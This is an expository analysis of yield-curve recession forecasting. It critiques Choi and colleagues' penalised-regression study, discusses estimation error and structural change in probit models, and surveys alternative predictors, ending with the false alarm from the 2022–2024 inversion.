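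If a single coefficient's log-likelihood is a parabola with curvature 10 and λ is 2, the penalty λ|b| moves the estimate 0.2 closer to zero. An estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and an estimate of 0.15 becomes zero. The slope of a squared penalty, λb², shrinks as b approaches zero, so that penalty would turn 0.5 into 0.36 and 0.15 into 0.11, and no value of λ would remove the predictor.

Choi and colleagues put the nine yields on a common scale, since otherwise the penalty would depend on how much each yield varies. They then raised λ from a very small value by about 7 per cent at a time until only two coefficients were non-zero. For forecasts 12 months ahead, this happened at λ = 0.354, leaving the seven-year and three-month yields.

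At every horizon, the two remaining yields were a longer and a shorter one with coefficients of opposite sign, so the procedure produced something like a term spread although it did not require one. The shorter yield's coefficient was always larger in absolute value, by a factor of 1.74 at three months ahead, 1.18 at 12 months and 1.07 at 24.

The pair of yields that the penalty keeps is not always the best-fitting of the 36 possible pairs. When Choi and colleagues extended the fitting data to 2005, the penalty kept the 20-year and three-month yields for forecasts 12 months ahead. The plain spread between those two had an average log-likelihood of −0.253, slightly worse than the conventional spread's −0.251. The likely reason is that the 20-year spread fits nearly as well with a smaller coefficient (1.27 against 1.41), and smaller coefficients are penalized less.

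### Better fit, worse forecasts

The contrast between the fitting months and the test months is sharpest for forecasts three months ahead. In the table, a positive coefficient on a yield means a higher yield lowers the recession probability. The paper gives only monthly averages. The totals come from multiplying the average difference from the benchmark by 412 for the fitting months and by 295 for the test months, so rounding in the averages can shift the totals by up to 0.4.

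| Three months ahead | Coefficients (long, short) | Average log-likelihood, fitting data | Log score, test data | Total against benchmark, fitting data (nats) | Total against benchmark, test data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.823, −0.823 | −0.333 | −0.367 | – | – |
| New maturities (ten-year, six-month) | 0.956, −0.956 | −0.319 | −0.380 | +5.8 | −3.8 |
| Free coefficients | 0.407, −0.769 | −0.288 | −0.458 | +18.5 | −26.8 |
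| Fully fitted (ten-year, six-month) | 0.453, −0.790 | −0.282 | −0.459 | +21.0 | −27.1 |

Fitting separate coefficients to the ten-year and three-month yields, instead of using their spread, adds one coefficient to the benchmark. This raised the log-likelihood by 18.5 nats, while Akaike's criterion requires a gain of only 1. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 37, which a useless predictor would exceed about once in a billion tries if months were independent. The gain also exceeds the 13 nats required by Takeuchi's criterion with a design effect of 13. Over the next 295 months, however, the larger model's log-likelihood was 26.8 nats lower than the benchmark's.

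Three months ahead, the benchmark in Choi and colleagues' comparison forecast poorly, and the version with free coefficients did worse. A forecaster who gave the recession share of the fitting months (57 in 412, or 13.8 per cent) as the probability every month from 1996 would have had a log score of about −0.32, better than the benchmark's −0.367. The ROC AUC on the test data was 0.521 for the benchmark and 0.519 with free coefficients, so both ranked the months little better than chance.

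Forecasting twelve months ahead is a fairer test, because the spread does help predict recessions at that horizon. The benchmark beat the constant forecast by about 19 nats over the test months. Freeing the coefficients gained 3.6 nats on the fitting data but lost 7.7 nats over the test months, or 40 per cent of the benchmark's advantage.

### Changing the maturities cost little

The next table gives the same totals for every horizon. The fitting data shrink from 412 months to 391 as the horizon grows, because the first outcome comes later.

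| Months ahead | Pair left by the penalty | New maturities: fitting data | New maturities: test data | Free coefficients: fitting data | Free coefficients: test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10-year, 6-month | +5.8 | −3.8 | +18.5 | −26.8 |
| 6 | 10-year, 6-month | +4.5 | −3.2 | +13.1 | −21.8 |
| 9 | 10-year, 3-month | 0 | 0 | +7.3 | −14.5 |
| 12 | 7-year, 3-month | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.6 | −7.7 |
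| 15 | 7-year, 3-month | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.6 | −3.5 |
| 18 | 20-year, 3-month | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | −2.1 |
| 21 | 20-year, 6-month | +3.9 | +3.2 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| 24 | 20-year, 1-year | +5.5 | +7.7 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

A new pair of maturities with equal and opposite coefficients never lost more than 4 nats, and it gained a little at horizons of 12 months or more. Choi and colleagues also attributed most of the loss to the coefficients, based on their own ratios.

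Searching over 36 pairs did less harm than might be expected because the yields move so closely together that 36 spreads amount to only a few independent attempts. Also, if all interest rates fall by three points, every plain spread stays the same and so does the forecast. This no longer holds when the coefficients on the yields are free.

Changing the maturities can make forecasts worse. When the fitting data ended in 2005, the penalty selected the 20-year and three-month yields for forecasts 12 months ahead, and this pair scored about 6 nats worse than the conventional spread over 175 test months. The case for a change is strongest at 24 months, where the 20-year yield minus the one-year yield beat the benchmark whether the fitting data ended in 1995, 2005 or 2015. The three test periods overlap, so these results are not independent. They are consistent with the idea that longer yields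 reflect expectations about a more distant future.

### A Bayes factor computed per month

Choi and colleagues judge these differences with a statistic they call the empirical Bayes factor. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probability under one model to its probability under another. On Harold Jeffreys's scale for interpreting it, a factor below √10, about 3.16, is hardly worth mentioning. The largest factor in their main results is 1.026, for the new maturities 24 months ahead, and they conclude that the evidence against the benchmark is very weak.

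The reported factor, however, is a monthly average. For the fully fitted model at three months ahead, exp(−0.459 + 0.367) = 0.912, which matches the published table. A true Bayes factor is the product of the monthly ratios over the whole test period, and Jeffreys' scale applies only to that product.

No model could have passed the threshold as applied. At 24 months the benchmark's log score is −0.299, so even a perfect forecast would have given a factor of only exp(0.299) = 1.35, well below the threshold of 3.16.

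Over 295 months, an average gain of 0.026 nats adds up to 7.7 nats, and exp(7.7) is about 2,200. This would be overwhelming evidence for the 20-year and one-year pair on Jeffreys' scale, but the months are dependent, and the calculation treats them as independent. The test data contain only three recessions and 28 recession months. Dividing the total by a design effect of 13, a rough correction, leaves 0.6 nats, or a factor of 1.8. Choi and colleagues are therefore probably right that the evidence is weak, although their arithmetic does not show it. The same correction reduces the 26.8 nats lost by the free coefficients to about 2.1, a factor of 8 in the benchmark's favour, which is respectable but far from conclusive.

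The paper also has a smaller discrepancy. The text gives 1.097 and 1.114 as the largest factors when the fitting data end in 2005 and 2015, but the largest in the corresponding tables are 1.029 and 1.028. The text also derives a weight of at most 0.53 for the best alternative in a model average, which has the same flaw because it comes from a factor for one month.

### Estimation error or a changed relation

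Choi and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts to estimation risk. They kept that explanation in the abstract when the *Journal of Forecasting* published the study in 2023, though they did not test it. The calculations below use their tables but are not theirs.

As the previous section derived, estimating one useless coefficient from 412 months worsens forecasts by an average of D/2 nats over the next 412 months, where D is the design effect, or 0.36 × D over 295 months. For that average to reach 26.8 nats, D would have to be about 75. It was roughly 13 for the term spread. The level of interest rates moves even more slowly than the spread, but the same formula gives a D of at most 17.5, even for a predictor that never changes between months.

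The in-sample gain provides a check that does not require D. A useless coefficient should, on average, lose as much on new data as it gained on the old, so a gain of 18.5 nats over 412 months implies a loss of about 13 nats over 295 months. The actual loss was twice that, and at horizons from six to 18 months it was two to three times the implied loss.

This is not enough to rule out estimation error. Thirteen nats is an average, and with only three test recessions the loss can vary a lot by chance. With D at 13, the same approximations put the standard deviation of the loss at about 19 nats, so a loss of 27 would not be surprising. Comparing several horizons doesn't help, because they share the same three recessions.

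The other possible explanation is that the relation between interest rates and recessions changed. This would hurt the free-coefficient model because its forecast depends on the level of interest rates as well as on the difference between them. If both yields rise by one point, the spread stays the same, and so does the benchmark's forecast. But in the free-coefficient model, with coefficients of 0.407 and −0.769, z rises by 0.769 − 0.407 = 0.362, which raises the odds of a recession by 44 per cent.

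The level of yields fell steeply. The ten-year yield averaged 8.55 per cent in 1990, 3.66 in 2008 and 2.14 in 2019, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. If both yields had been 4.89 points lower in 2008 than in 1990, leaving the spread unchanged, z would have been 1.77 lower, and a forecast of 20 per cent at 1990 yields would have become 4 per cent. Over the 18 recession months of 2008–2009, a cut of that size lowers the log likelihood by 29 nats, about as much as the whole observed loss. Lower forecasts also raise it somewhat in expansion months, so the comparison shows only that a fall in rates was large enough to cause the loss.

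Two patterns in the tables fit this account. First, the effect of a one-point rise in both yields on z shrinks from 0.36 at three months ahead to 0.18 at 12 and 0.05 at 24, and the test-data loss from freeing the coefficients shrinks with it, from 27 nats to 8 to nothing. Second, freeing the coefficients barely worsened the ranking of months. At nine months ahead, it lost 14.5 nats but lowered the ROC AUC only from 0.780 to 0.767. The problem was the size of the probabilities, as one would expect if a slow decline in rates had pushed them all down.

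Choi and colleagues also moved the end of the fitting data forward, and the extra coefficient weakened as recent recessions entered.

| Fitting data end | Coefficients, three months ahead (ten-year, three-month) | Rise in z when both yields rise one point | Gain on fitting data (nats) | Loss on test data (nats) | Test months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | 0.407, −0.769 | 0.36 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 295 |
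| December 2005 | 0.399, −0.724 | 0.33 | 17.6 | 19.6 | 175 |
| December 2015 | 0.291, −0.481 | 0.19 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 55 |

If the level of rates had a stable effect, the gain on the fitting data would have grown with the number of months, from 18.5 nats over 412 months to about 29 over 652. Instead it halved, which counts strongly against a stable effect. The effect may never have existed, or it may have faded.

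Earlier work suggests that the effect was real for a time. Wright added the level of the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers, to a probit on the term spread, using quarterly data from 1964 to 2005. For a recession within four quarters, Wright's published criterion implies that this one coefficient gained about 20 nats. For forecasts made from 1980 to 2005, it also cut the root mean square error (the square root of the Brier score) from 0.37 to 0.34. The level of rates helped in this test, which began in 1980, and hurt in one that began in 1996. The recessions of 1980 and 1981–1982, which came at very high interest rates, fall in Wright's test period but in Choi and colleagues' fitting data. Wright found no statistically significant change in the coefficients, but suspected that with so few recessions the tests could miss even a large change.

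With more recent data, the level of rates doesn't seem to help predict recessions. The San Francisco Fed's *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve* (2018), by Michael Bauer and Thomas Mertens, reports that when a model of recessions 12 months ahead includes a short and a long rate separately, only the difference between them matters. Choi and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, since freeing the coefficients at 12 months ahead gains only about 0.6 nats with fitting data to 2015.

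Cooper, Fuhrer and Olivei (2020), in *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, reconcile the two by arguing that the level of the funds rate matters only relative to a neutral rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Because the neutral rate moves, a funds rate of 4 per cent may be loose policy in one decade and tight in another. They fitted a probit on monthly data from 1966 to 2009, using the spread and the gap between the funds rate and an estimate of the neutral rate. The coefficient on the gap was 0.24 before 1987 and 0.40 after, and was statistically significant in both periods. A model with fixed coefficients on raw yields cannot allow for a falling neutral rate, and would treat every recession after 2000 as unlikely.

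The neutral rate in the model is an estimate that draws on later data a forecaster would not have had at the time. The model's estimate for the period after 1987 is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.15 on a coefficient of 0.40. In August and September 2019 the model gave about a 30 per cent chance of recession a year ahead, compared with 55 per cent from the spread alone.

Bordo and Haubrich (2020), in *Low Interest Rates, Policy, and the Predictive Content of the Yield Curve*, give a reason to be cautious about treating low rates as the cause. They found that the spread helped to predict US output only sporadically between 1957 and 2019, which supports the view that the relation changes over time. But in the quarterly data on output relative to its potential, the periods when the spread helped were not significantly related to whether the Federal Reserve was holding rates very low.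 However, they studied output rather than recessions, and their sample contains only one long spell of low rates.

A good part of the loss probably arose because the level of rates helped predict recessions during the inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s, but what counted as a high or low level later changed. Estimation error surely explains some of the loss too. The two causes are hard to separate, because a wrong coefficient on the level does little harm while rates stay near their old average and a lot once they leave it. Estimation error shrinks as data accumulate, and a forecaster can reduce it by pulling coefficients toward zero. If the relation has changed, however, extra decades of old data may make the forecast worse, and the forecaster does better to redefine the predictor so that its meaning stays constant, as the spread's does when short and long rates move by the same amount.

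Holding the coefficients fixed also exaggerates the loss a real forecaster would have had from using the fitted spread. Someone who re-estimated the model each month would have seen the level effect weaken after 2008, but too late to help forecast that recession. Even with fitting data to the end of 2005, the loss over the following 175 months was almost 20 nats.

### A model with one recession to learn from

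Estimation error is much easier to see in another part of the study. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 30-year yield added to the list of candidates and the US leading index included in every model. The index is a composite of series that tend to turn before the economy does. The fitting data for this version start in June 1982, so the first usable outcome at 15 months ahead is September 1983. That leaves 148 months of data with only one recession, which lasted eight months in 1990–1991.

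With free coefficients on the ten-year and three-month yields, the ROC AUC on the fitting data was 1.000. A single misordered pair among the 8 × 140 = 1,120 pairs of a recession month and an expansion month would have lowered it to 0.999, so the two yields and the index separate the recession completely from the expansion. As the previous section explained, maximum likelihood has no finite solution in that case.

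The table nevertheless gives finite coefficients of 2.273 on the ten-year yield, −1.887 on the three-month yield and 0.418 on the index. The average log-likelihood is −0.073, whereas a separated fit can get close to zero. The benchmark with the index does slightly better, at −0.071. It is a special case of the free-coefficient model, so it could not fit better if the free-coefficient model were at its true maximum. The same reversal occurs at six of the eight horizons.

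These cannot be the unpenalised estimates that the paper describes. Choi and colleagues used the Python package scikit-learn, whose logistic regression adds a penalty on squared coefficients unless the user turns it off. Such a penalty would explain the reversal, because it is larger for separate coefficients of 2.273 and −1.887 than for a single slope of 2.589 on the spread. This explanation is an inference from the numbers. In the main results, with more than 390 fitting months and smaller coefficients, a penalty of that size would hardly matter.

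On the test data the free-coefficient model scored −0.314 and the benchmark with the index −0.232, a total difference of 24 nats. Without the index, and with 35 years of fitting data, freeing the same two coefficients at the same horizon had lowered the total score by 3.5 nats. The level effect also changed sign, since a one-point rise in both yields raised z by 0.11 in the longer sample and lowered it by 0.39 in the shorter one. Interest rates were high early in the shorter sample, and no recession followed. The three-month yield averaged 9.92 per cent in 1984, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 3-Month Constant Maturity*. Because the shorter sample had only one recession to offset those years, the fitted model linked high rates to a lower probability of recession.

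### Reweighting, and the limits of the claim

Some machine-learning practitioners would object that recession months are too rare for a model to learn from, and would give them more weight. Choi and colleagues tried this with the usual weights, 1/(2r) for a recession month and 1/(2(1 − r)) for an expansion month, where r is the share of recession months. With r = 0.14, the weights are 3.57 and 0.58, so each recession month counts as much as about six expansion months.

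Reweighting made free coefficients look worse. At three months ahead, the weighted log score on the test data was −0.772 for the benchmark and −1.519 with free coefficients. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the weights apply to the scoring as well as the fitting. Still, the wider gap is consistent with a model that gave recessions after 1995 too little probability, since each miss now counts six times as much. The coefficients also grew in size, to 0.642 and −1.175, which made the forecast depend even more on the level of rates. The new pair of maturities had lost little to the benchmark at short horizons before reweighting, but now it lost more. At six months ahead it scored −0.866, against −0.750 for the benchmark.

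Reweighting adds no recessions to the sample, and the model's output is no longer the probability of a recession, because the fit treats recession and expansion as equally common. To recover that probability, a forecaster has to subtract ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.8 from z, which turns a reweighted forecast of 50 per cent into 14 per cent.

Two further checks gave similar results. Most of the alternatives did worse than the benchmark when measured by mean squared error instead of log score, but the best had an error 3.6 per cent smaller than the benchmark's. Controlling for stock-market volatility or market liquidity instead of the leading index did not change the conclusion.

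Choi and colleagues write that their result should not count as evidence against machine learning in general, since they tried one form of penalty and many other methods exist. They also used that penalty only to improve a spread between two yields, and did not try to use the whole yield curve.

Choi and colleagues chose the penalty λ so that exactly two yields would remain, and did not look for the λ that would forecast best. At nine months ahead the remaining yields were the conventional pair, so the same two yields appear with and without the penalty. The penalty shrank their coefficients from 1.031 and −1.295 to 0.926 and −1.191, and cut the model's shortfall against the benchmark on the test data from 14.5 nats to 13.3. Shrinking both coefficients by about a tenth leaves most of the level effect in place. A penalty on the level effect alone would have addressed the problem more directly.

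## Drawing up a short list of predictors

Choi and colleagues searched among 36 pairs of Treasury yields that all move together, so the search did little harm to their forecasts. A forecaster who looks beyond Treasury yields can choose from hundreds of less similar series, and searching among those does far more harm. The usual way to avoid this is to write down a few predictors, with a reason for each, before fitting anything. How well this works depends on where the reasons came from.

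### What a reason is worth

Adding a useless predictor chosen in advance worsens the forecast by D/2 nats on average, where D is the design effect. Adding the best-fitting of 100 useless predictors typically worsens it by about seven times as much. Fixing the list in advance avoids this extra loss, but estimating each coefficient on the list still adds error.

An economic reason for using a predictor also gives the expected sign of its coefficient. If a high credit spread should raise the risk of recession, the forecaster can drop that predictor whenever its estimated coefficient is negative. The estimate for a useless predictor is as likely to be negative as positive, so this rule sets it to zero half the time and cuts the average loss from D/2 to D/4 nats. When D is 13, that is a reduction of about 3 nats for each useless predictor. The rule does little harm when the predictor is real,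 because the estimate of a strong effect rarely has the wrong sign.

The larger benefit is that a reasoned list contains fewer useless predictors to begin with. Suppose that two series in a list of 100 help to forecast recessions, and that 60 per cent of helpful series and 5 per cent of useless ones pass a test. On average, 1.2 helpful series and 4.9 useless ones will pass, so only about 20 per cent of the selected series are helpful. If a reasoned list has six series, three of them helpful, about 92 per cent of those that pass the same test are helpful.

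Some criteria for the list have nothing to do with fit. In *Nowcasting Recession Risk*, Furno and Giannone (2024) wanted to estimate whether the economy is in recession now, and required predictors that come out monthly, arrive promptly and are hardly ever revised. For the United States they chose a survey of manufacturing purchasing managers and an index of financial stress that the European Central Bank maintains. Past recessions may still have influenced this list indirectly. Furno and Giannone note that researchers introduced the stress index in 2012 and calculated it back to 1980, so its designers had already seen the financial crisis of 2008, one of the six recessions in the data.

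The problem is worse for leading indexes. Estrella and Mishkin (1998), in *Predicting U.S. Recessions*, point out that the designers of many such indexes chose the components and weights to fit past business cycles. Such an index adds only one coefficient to a model, but its designers may have searched dozens of series to build it.

Even the benchmark was partly chosen by a search. Estrella and Mishkin compared 27 series at eight horizons. They also tried several versions of the term spread, and the ten-year minus the three-month yield forecast best out-of-sample, although the others gave similar results. So a forecaster who lists this spread for economic reasons is also relying on a comparison that used the recessions from 1973 to 1991. The forecaster can guard against this by giving most weight to how a predictor has performed since it was published.

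### The term spread

Estrella and Mishkin offer two reasons why the spread should forecast recessions. First, a rise in short-term rates flattens the yield curve and later slows the economy. Second, long yields reflect expectations about inflation and real interest rates, which tend to move with growth. Monetary policy is probably not the whole explanation, since in their earlier work the spread still had predictive power after they controlled for measures of policy.

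Their quarterly data run from 1959 to early 1995. For each of the 27 series, they fitted one probit on the series alone and another that added the spread, to forecast whether the economy would be in recession one to eight quarters later. The out-of-sample forecasts start in 1971 and cover four recessions. They measured accuracy with a pseudo R², which is 0 for a constant forecast, 1 for a perfect one and negative for one worse than the constant. In these forecasts, a value of 0.30 means the log-likelihood loss is about a third smaller than the constant forecast's.

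| Quarters ahead | Spread, in-sample | Spread, out-of-sample | Spread and stock prices, out-of-sample | Spread and GDP growth, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.236 | 0.316 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.328 | 0.367 | 0.301 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 0.230 |
| 5 | 0.256 | 0.155 | 0.161 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.120 | 0.071 |

In-sample, adding GDP growth to the spread improved or matched the fit at every horizon. Out-of-sample, it improved forecasts only one quarter ahead. Stock prices were the only addition that consistently improved forecasts beyond one quarter, but after the crash of October 1987, the model that included them falsely signaled a recession in 1988.

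Estrella and Mishkin also used coefficients estimated on data from 1959–1995 to predict recessions between 1953 and 1959, and got a pseudo R² of up to 0.19. The spread's later record is good. Liberty Street Economics reports that a term-spread model's estimated probability rose above 50 per cent before every recession since 1972, including the three since Estrella and Mishkin's paper. That model uses the full history to estimate its coefficients, so a forecaster at the time would have seen different probabilities. Wright found that the spread alone gave nearly even odds of a recession in 1995 and again in 1998, but no recession followed within four quarters either time.

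The success in 2020 deserves less credit than the others. Puglia and Tucker calculated, for each of nine predictors, the level at which a one-predictor probit puts the chance of a recession within twelve months at 50 per cent. Here are five of them, with their values in June 2019:

| Predictor | Level that gives 50 per cent | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Term spread | below 0.34 points | −0.08 |
| Excess bond premium | above 0.61 points | −0.15 |
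| Federal funds rate | above 9.29 per cent | 2.38 |
| S&P 500, change over three months | below −11.3 per cent | +3.0 |
| Leading Economic Index, change over three months | below −0.65 per cent | 0.00 |

The other four were also below 50 per cent, so the term spread was the only one of the nine above it. A recession began within the year, but the pandemic caused it. No bond investor in June 2019 could have expected the pandemic, and nobody knows whether there would have been a recession without it.

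### The federal funds rate

Wright added the federal funds rate because the yield spread reflects both expected short-term rates and a term premium, the extra return that investors want for holding long bonds. If the premium falls, the curve flattens even though monetary policy is no tighter, and cheaper long-term borrowing should help the economy. The funds rate measures policy without the effect of the term premium.

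Wright's quarterly data, which contain six recessions, supported adding the funds rate. At the four-quarter horizon, the gain was about 20 nats and the funds rate had a t-statistic of 3.5. Wright also wrote that, in principle, the real funds rate, which subtracts inflation, should be the better measure of policy. But when the model included both rates, the real rate was not significant and out-of-sample errors increased.

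In early 2006 a model using the spread alone put the chance of a recession within four quarters at over 50 per cent. Wright's models that included the funds rate put it at around 20 per cent, which Wright called "arguably more reasonable". No recession came in those four quarters, so the lower forecast was closer to the outcome. But the NBER dates the next recession from December 2007, and anyone who had taken the lower forecast as a reason to stop worrying would have been badly wrong.

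Later evidence weakens the case for using the level of interest rates as a predictor. Choi and colleagues found that a model in which the level of yields could matter lost accuracy after 1995. Puglia and Tucker's threshold shows why. The funds rate alone gives even odds of a recession only when it reaches 9.29 per cent, and it was last that high in 1989, so it could not have given even odds of any recession since.

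A forecaster can keep Wright's idea but define the predictor differently. Crump and Gospodinov, writing for Liberty Street Economics, use the three-month yield minus its average over the previous three years. This measures whether rates have risen recently, so a value of 2 percentage points means much the same in 1981 as in 2023. It sensibly addresses the problem of falling rates, although it didn't prevent a false alarm after 2022.

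### The excess bond premium

Companies pay a higher interest rate than the government to borrow, and the difference is called the credit spread. Part of it covers the risk that the company defaults. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek (2012) subtracted an estimate of that part to construct the excess bond premium, which rises when investors become less willing to bear credit risk. Companies then find borrowing expensive and may cut investment and hiring. Puglia and Tucker report that Favara and colleagues (2016) found that the power of credit spreads to predict recessions lies in this premium.

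In Puglia and Tucker's data, the premium was high before the recessions after 1991, when the yield curve often gave a weaker signal. This is a good argument for listing both. But their series begins in 1972, and the premium's designers could see how credit markets had behaved before the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions. Only one recession has occurred since, and the premium was below its average in June 2019.

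The record of the commercial paper spread, an older credit predictor, is a reason for caution. The spread is the difference between the six-month rates that companies and the Treasury pay. Economists had already recommended it when Estrella and Mishkin found that it was a significant predictor of recession one quarter ahead in their full sample. Out of sample, however, its pseudo R² was negative at every horizon from one to eight quarters. King, Levin and Perli (2007) later found that credit spreads improved forecasts, but they used only data after 1987, which contained two complete recessions.

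### Near-term and lagged spreads

The near-term forward spread compares the three-month interest rate that bond prices imply for six quarters ahead with the three-month rate today, as *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (2022) defines it. The implied future rate comes from two yields. With continuously compounded annual rates, it is

f = 7 × (yield at 1.75 years) − 6 × (yield at 1.5 years).

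If those yields are 3.95 and 4.00 per cent, f is 3.65 per cent. If today's three-month rate is 4.30 per cent, the near-term spread is −0.65 points, which means investors expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates. An error of 0.05 points in the 1.75-year yield would change f by 0.35 points, so this predictor needs carefully estimated yields.

Engstrom and Sharpe (2018) argue in *The Near-Term Forward Yield Spread as a Leading Indicator* that the near-term forward spread predicts recessions better than the difference between ten-year and two-year yields. They reason that investors price in rate cuts when they expect the economy to weaken, and that yields beyond two years add distortion but no information. In a Federal Reserve (2018) note published that June, they put both spreads in one model. The near-term spread was significant at the 1 per cent level, while the ten-year minus two-year spread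 had a p-value of 0.43. Across five versions of the comparison, however, the near-term spread's p-value rose as high as 0.18. The two spreads move closely together, so a few recessions are not enough to show with confidence which predicts better.

In March 2022 the ten-year minus two-year spread was close to zero, and financial commentators were warning of recession. In a Federal Reserve (2022) note, Engstrom and Sharpe called the faith in that spread "probably spurious" and pointed to their own near-term spread, which was well above zero. They were right about 2022, but by the end of that year the near-term spread had also turned negative, and no recession followed.

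Lagged spreads may help because the yield curve often steepens again before a recession starts, once the Federal Reserve has begun to cut short-term rates or investors expect it to. A forecaster looking three months ahead may therefore see a normal curve and miss the useful fact that it was inverted six months earlier. Liu and Moench (2016), as Puglia and Tucker summarise them, found that the current spread predicts best four to six quarters ahead, and that adding its past values significantly improves forecasts at shorter horizons. In Estrella and Mishkin's (1998) tests, by contrast, a second lag improved out-of-sample forecasts only for broad stock indexes. The two studies used different samples and measures of accuracy, so neither settles whether lagged spreads help.

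### Leading indexes

A leading index needs only one coefficient, and its components cover parts of the economy that bond yields do not. But an index fitted to past recessions can be worse at predicting new ones. The US Commerce Department's index, which combined eleven series, had a pseudo R² of 0.236 one quarter ahead in Estrella and Mishkin's full sample but 0.121 out of sample. It had almost no value four quarters ahead.

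In 1989 James Stock and Mark Watson published a more sophisticated index, built from seven series with several lags of each. It failed its first real test, the recession that began the next year. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (1992), they traced an important part of the error to financial variables, which had worked when tight monetary policy caused recessions but did not work in 1990. They then examined 45 economic indicators. Almost all had missed the 1990 recession, and the few that caught it had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. Stock and Watson wrote that it was easy to see afterwards which indicators had worked, but "the challenge is how they could have been identified ex ante."

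The Conference Board, a business research group, now publishes the main US leading index. One of the index's ten components is a yield spread, so a forecaster who lists both the index and the term spread counts some of the same information twice.

### Records since publication

A predictor's record is most informative for recessions that happened after economists proposed it. The dates below are those of the works discussed above, though some of the ideas are a little older.

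| Predictor | Published | US recessions since |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and Watson's leading index | 1989 | 4 |
| Term spread | 1998 | 3 |
| Federal funds rate added to the spread | 2006 | 2 |
| Excess bond premium | 2012 | 1 |
| Lagged spreads | 2016 | 1 |
| Near-term forward spread | 2018 | 1 |

The single recession in the last three rows is the pandemic recession, so those predictors have no useful record of predicting recessions since their publication. They do have a record during expansions, of which the years after 2022 were the hardest to forecast.

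### The inversion of 2022–2024

The ten-year Treasury yield was below the three-month yield from late 2022 until late 2024. In May 2023, when it was about 1.7 percentage points below, the New York Fed's model gave a 70.85 per cent chance of recession in May 2024, which Benzinga reported as the highest figure since April 1982. The formula gives the same result, since a spread of −1.71 makes z equal to 0.549 and Φ(0.549) is 0.7085. The forecast exceeds 50 per cent whenever the spread is below −0.84.

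May 2024 was not a recession month, and by December 2026 the NBER had dated no recession since 2020. Models with extra predictors produced very different probabilities over these years:

| Source | Predictors | Probability | Recession forecast for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | spread | 71% | May 2024 |
| Econbrowser | spread, three-month rate, debt service, foreign spread | 41% | May 2024 |
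| Econbrowser | spread, three-month rate, debt service | 24% | May 2024 |
| Econbrowser | spread, three-month rate | 60% | July 2024 |
| Econbrowser | spread, three-month rate, debt service | 20% | July 2024 |
| Liberty Street, late 2023 | spread, three-month rate against its three-year average | 83% | start within a year |
| Liberty Street, April 2025 | spread | 51% | start within a year |
| Liberty Street, April 2025 | spread, three-month rate against its three-year average | 75% | start within a year |

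The leading index also gave a false alarm. By May 2024 the Conference Board had withdrawn its recession signal, though its index was still falling, according to YieldReport's *No US recession, just serious headwinds; CB April leading index falls continue* (2024).

Suppose the simplest model gave a 55 per cent probability of recession for each of 24 months without one. Its log loss would be 0.80 nats a month, against 0.15 for a forecaster who always gave 13.8 per cent, the recession share in Choi and colleagues' fitting data. Over two years the difference is about 16 nats. In their test from 1996 to 2020, the spread's total advantage over that constant forecast was 19 nats, so one long inversion would cancel most of the gain from 25 years.

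The false alarm is still only one event. A forecaster who follows the yield curve might give a 70 per cent chance of recession after an inversion, while one who ignores it gives 25 per cent, about the base rate for a twelve-month window. If no recession comes, the second forecaster gave that outcome 2.5 times the probability the first did (0.75 against 0.30). If one does come, the first gave it 2.8 times the probability the second did (0.70 against 0.25). One false alarm therefore cancels roughly one success. The yield spread has three successes since 1998, or two not counting the pandemic recession, so the balance still favours it. Chance could also explain the miss, since a 70 per cent forecast should fail three times in ten.

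The most common of economists' more specific explanations is that term premiums were unusually low, partly because central banks had bought so many bonds, which made the yield curve look more alarming than investors' expectations were. If low premiums had reduced the spread by one percentage point in May 2023, the corrected spread would have been −0.71, and the New York Fed's formula would have given a recession probability of 47 per cent. A two-point correction gives 24 per cent, and reaching the base rate of 11.8 per cent takes about 2.7 points. Low premiums could therefore explain a good part of the error, but they would have to be extraordinarily low to explain all of it.

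There are other reasons for caution about this explanation. Puglia and Tucker use changes in the term premium instead of its level because the standard models disagree about the level, yet forecasters would need the level to correct the spread. In Wright's sample, a proxy for the premium added nothing significant at horizons of two or four quarters. The near-term forward spread should suffer much less from this distortion, since it uses no yield beyond two years, but it also turned negative. Wright had also used low premiums to explain the flat curve of 2006, and cited Britain as an economy that kept growing despite an inverted curve, but both Britain and the United States were in recession in 2008.

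A second explanation is that borrowers were less exposed to higher rates than in earlier cycles. The debt-service ratio measures the share of income that households and businesses spend on interest and repayments. In Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities for June 2025* (2024), adding it reduced the probability for July 2024 from 60 to 20 per cent. The mechanism is plausible, because a rise in policy rates does less damage when many borrowers have fixed-rate loans. But Econbrowser's (2024) estimates from a month earlier, for May 2024, are fitted probabilities from a sample running from March 1985 to June 2024, which already included most of the year in which the expected recession did not arrive. That sample has only four recessions, and the largest version of the model estimates four coefficients besides the intercept.

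A third possibility is that the relation between the yield curve and recessions changed after the Federal Reserve began buying bonds in 2008. This is very hard to test because the only recession to start since then lasted two months, which leaves very few recession months for fitting a separate model to the later period.

Economists have mostly added predictors when the simple forecast looked too high. Wright's forecast of 20 per cent in 2006 is one example. A Federal Reserve (2018) note from March reported that the flatter yield curve had raised the probability of recession and that a larger model lowered it. Adding the debt-service ratio also lowered the forecast in 2024. In each case the lower forecast was closer to what happened over its horizon, which is not surprising when three quarters of twelve-month windows contain no recession. An economist who finds a forecast of 60 per cent implausible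 and looks for a variable that reduces it is also searching through predictors, even if there is a good reason to include the new one.

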